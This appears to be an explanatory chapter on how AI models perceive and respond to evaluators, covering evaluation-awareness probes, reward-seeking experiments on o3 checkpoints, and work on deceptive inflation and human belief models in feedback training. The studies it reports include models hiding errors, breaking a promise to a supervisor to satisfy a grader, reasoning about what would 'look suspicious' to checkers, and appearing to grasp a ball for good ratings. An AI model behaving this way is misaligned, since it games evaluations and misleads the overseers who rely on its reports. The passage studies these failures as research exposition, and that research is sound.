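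A model may register the difference between an evaluation and real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and inspect. They compared each model's activations on pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether other prompts fell towards the "user" or "evaluator" end of that direction. At each model's best layer, this separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

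They then collected 3,000 responses from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and had GPT-5.4 look for any sign that the model thought it was being tested. It found none in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses. The prompts that looked most like tests internally did not tend to be the ones on which a model mentioned testing. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 for every model, and for four of the six it was no higher than the correlation for a random direction.

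Heidari and colleagues have some evidence that, in several models, the internal direction has something to do with testing and doesn't only track the many other differences between benchmark questions and chat messages. When they pushed these models' activations towards the "evaluator" end, the models mentioned testing more often. An unsteered model still may not use the direction to reach anything like the belief that it is being tested, and the weak correlation is no reason to assume that it does.

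### What an evaluator can observe

Many of a model's evaluators in training are computer programs. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times, and an automated *grader* scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in this training, before any safety training. These versions often reasoned about their graders in writing.

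Some of that reasoning concerned what a grader could check. In one transcript, the model inferred that the grader would run *unit tests*, short programs that check whether code works, and that an unfinished task would therefore fail however well the model explained the problem. This guess is plausible, since unit tests are a common way to grade code. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report of a model reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Here the model guessed what an observer would conclude, without assuming that there would be one.

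Such examples show that models sometimes consider what an evaluator sees, but they do not show how accurately models judge it. Højmark and colleagues say they selected their transcripts to illustrate a point, and they did not count right and wrong guesses. They note that a model can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what the grader rewards, and that the written reasoning of current models suggests such mistakes do happen.

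This wouldn't be hard to measure, since whoever sets up a test controls what the evaluator sees. A researcher could let Nora open the patients' records in half of the sessions, ask the system after each session whether she had been able to, and count how often it was right. The right answer would be as definite as the location of Vicki's violin, and the researcher wouldn't have to rely on Nora's account of her own mind.

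### What an evaluator wants

Højmark and colleagues were mainly interested in *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

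To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

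| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend, though weaker on some tasks, for trivial coding style choices such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family.

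These results are good evidence that a model can have beliefs about what its evaluator wants and act on them. They don't show that such beliefs are accurate, because Højmark and colleagues invented the ones in this study. In one transcript, the model wrote that it knew "from training details" that graders reward single quotation marks, but its only source was the fictional documents. Its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, as it was for the couples who predicted each other's opinions.

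A model may also guess what one party wants from what another wants. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference. One model, which had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a particular coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Ben might similarly reason that the hospital's director wants whatever the board wants. The inference is reasonable, but it made the experiments impossible to interpret, since a model might adopt the grader's preference because it assumed that users shared it. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the two parties opposite preferences in later experiments.

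They also stated the preferences in the prompt instead of training them in, and some models then wavered over what the test was for. The late version of o3 was told that the grader preferred double quotation marks and the leadership preferred single ones. It first reasoned that it needed double ones to score well. Then it considered that the test might be meant to check whether it would follow the leadership even if that lowered its grade, and it submitted single ones. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 considered whether the stated preference was a trap.

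The model's reasoning now has to cover what the evaluator wants, what the evaluator is trying to find out, and whether the preference in the prompt is sincere. Each further hypothesis can reverse the answer, and the prompt may contain nothing to decide between them. In one setup, GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by margins of 19 and 40 percentage points. After Højmark and colleagues added a single line to the prompt, it sided against the grader by 9 and 5 points. They link this shift to how often GPT-5.5 took the conflict for a test, but the written reasoning usually didn't clearly explain the final choice. It was mostly long and exploratory, and they couldn't tell which of its hypotheses had determined the choice.

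### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happened

Evaluators' beliefs also matter to anyone who wants to learn from their feedback. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce what they prefer. Each rating depends on what the evaluator values and on what she believes the system did.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what follows when a human evaluator sees only part of what happens. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to install software but sees only a log. If the log contains no error message, she can't tell whether the assistant left the computer untouched or tried to install the software, failed, and hid the error.

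Suppose, for illustration, that the user values an untouched computer at 0 and a failed installation at −10. She sees no error message and is 90 per cent sure that the assistant left the computer untouched, so she gives a rating of −1 (0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 10). Her rating is 1 too low if she is right and 9 too high if the installation failed. As long as nine in ten logs without an error message come from untouched computers, her ratings of these results are right on average. But if training changes the system so that only half of them do, the average true value of the results falls to −5 while she still rates them −1.

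Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that training succeeds in maximizing how good things look to her. If the resulting system is not also the best one by her real values, then compared with the best one it must lead her to overrate it more, sacrifice something she values to make a good impression, or both. They call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. A letter-drafting system would be overjustifying if it padded every letter with reassuring detail that made the letter worse for the patient who has to read it. Neither requires the system to have any belief about the evaluator, because training on her ratings would be enough to produce them.

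The problem disappears in one case, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. If the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaved, her ratings would be right on average even if she saw nothing.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

If we know what an evaluator thought she was rating, we can interpret her rating accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a real experiment from 2017, in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the evaluators gave it good ratings. Ordinary training treats those ratings as judgments of what the hand did, so it rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré would instead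 treat them as judgments of what the evaluators *believed* the hand did. The ratings then correctly show that people want the hand to grasp the ball.

The earlier work by Lang and colleagues had represented an evaluator's belief as a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic. In their *human belief model*, the evaluator thinks in terms of a limited number of *features*, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Each feature has a value to her, which may be negative, and she believes it to be present to some degree:

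feedback = (believed strength of feature 1 × its value) + (believed strength of feature 2 × its value) + …

The value of what actually happened is the same sum, with the actual strengths in place of the believed ones. If holding the ball has a value of 10, the hovering hand gets feedback of 10 (1 × 10), although what it did was worth 0 (0 × 10).

Even someone who knows all of the evaluator's beliefs may not be able to recover her values. Suppose Nora rates discharge letters for clarity and accuracy. She has no access to the patients' records, so she takes a letter to be exactly as accurate as it is clear. She gives 6 to a letter that she believes has a strength of 1 on both features, 12 to one with a strength of 2, and 18 to one with a strength of 3. Every rating is the shared strength multiplied by the *sum* of the two values, so the ratings reveal that the values add up to 6 and nothing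 more. A thousand further letters of this kind would not help:

| Value of accuracy | Value of clarity | Rating for a letter she believes has 1 of each | Real worth of a clear but inaccurate letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | −4 | 6 | −4 |

The three rows fit her ratings equally well, but they imply different ratings for a letter with a clarity of 1 and an accuracy of 0. The uncertainty matters only because such letters can exist. If every letter were as accurate as it is clear, the sum would be enough.

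Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and prove that it disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the things she rates together cover every combination of features that can really occur. "Cover" here means that each real combination can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations she believed she saw. In Nora's case, one more letter would be enough. If she believes that it has a clarity of 1 and an accuracy of 0, and rates it 1, then clarity is worth 1 and accuracy must be worth 5. Prior knowledge about her values can also remove the ambiguity. If we already knew that accuracy was worth five times as much to her as clarity, the sum of 6 would be enough to determine both values.

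An evaluator's ratings can reveal her preferences even when she is wrong about what she sees. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, someone reviews computer code and overlooks a security flaw. If she never believes that any of the code has a flaw, her ratings don't reveal how much she minds flaws, or even whether she dislikes them. But suppose, with invented ratings, that she gives 5 to the code whose flaw she overlooked because she believes it is valid, and −3 to code she believes is valid but flawed. The difference shows that a flaw is worth −8 to her. Her mistake about the first piece of code doesn't affect this inference as long as whoever interprets her ratings knows that she overlooked the flaw.

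That last condition is hard to meet. Someone who assumed the evaluators knew that the robot hand was only hovering in front of the ball would conclude that they liked it to hover there. With this method, mistakes about an evaluator's beliefs therefore lead to mistakes about her values, much as Ben's assumptions about whether Nora minded getting wet affected what he concluded about her forecast. Lang and Forré point out that one can always construct a trivial belief model whose only feature is "goodness". It fits any feedback, but building it requires already knowing how good everything is, which is what one was trying to learn from the feedback.

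Lang and Forré do relax the condition. A more general belief model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. Its ambiguity is at least as large as the true model's. If it has no ambiguity, it leads to the right values even though nobody knows exactly how the evaluator thinks. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, on the hypothesis that those features are rich enough to express the evaluator's concepts. This proposal is untested. Language models have done poorly at estimating what colleagues and shoppers know, which is a reason for caution, although a model might do better with an evaluator whose ratings it could study at length.

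### When evaluators are wrong about their own values

Lang and Forré list three reasons why people can't simply tell a system how good its behaviour was. People may not see everything the system did. They may lack the competence to judge what they see, for example when checking a difficult proof. Even someone who judged every feature correctly may not have full access to her own values, and so may be unable to say how much the behaviour as a whole is worth to her.

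The belief model deals with the first two, but not the third. To keep the mathematics manageable, Lang and Forré explicitly assume in the main part of their work that the evaluator can compute her feedback directly from her values. The model therefore corrects for her mistakes about the system, but not for her mistakes about herself.

Suppose Nora thinks of herself as a thorough nurse and rates letters as if detail were worth 4 to her and brevity 1. But short letters serve her purposes best, and the true values are 1 for detail and 4 for brevity. She reads every letter correctly, and her beliefs cover every possible combination of features, so there is no ambiguity. The method returns 4 for detail and 1 for brevity, the values she *applies*, and further ratings will only confirm them.

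Comparisons may be better than ratings in this respect. Nora might pick the shorter of two letters without being able to say why. Training from human feedback usually relies on such choices, on the assumption that they implicitly reflect people's values. But people's choices also reflect things they don't value. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers tended to choose the stockings on the right, and a system that learned from their choices might conclude that people like stockings to be in that position.

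Feedback alone can't show that an evaluator is wrong about her own values, because someone who really had the values she thinks she has would give the same ratings. A researcher would need evidence from outside the feedback. If the evaluator rates draft letters to patients, for example, the researcher could check which ones she sent unchanged and which she rewrote first.
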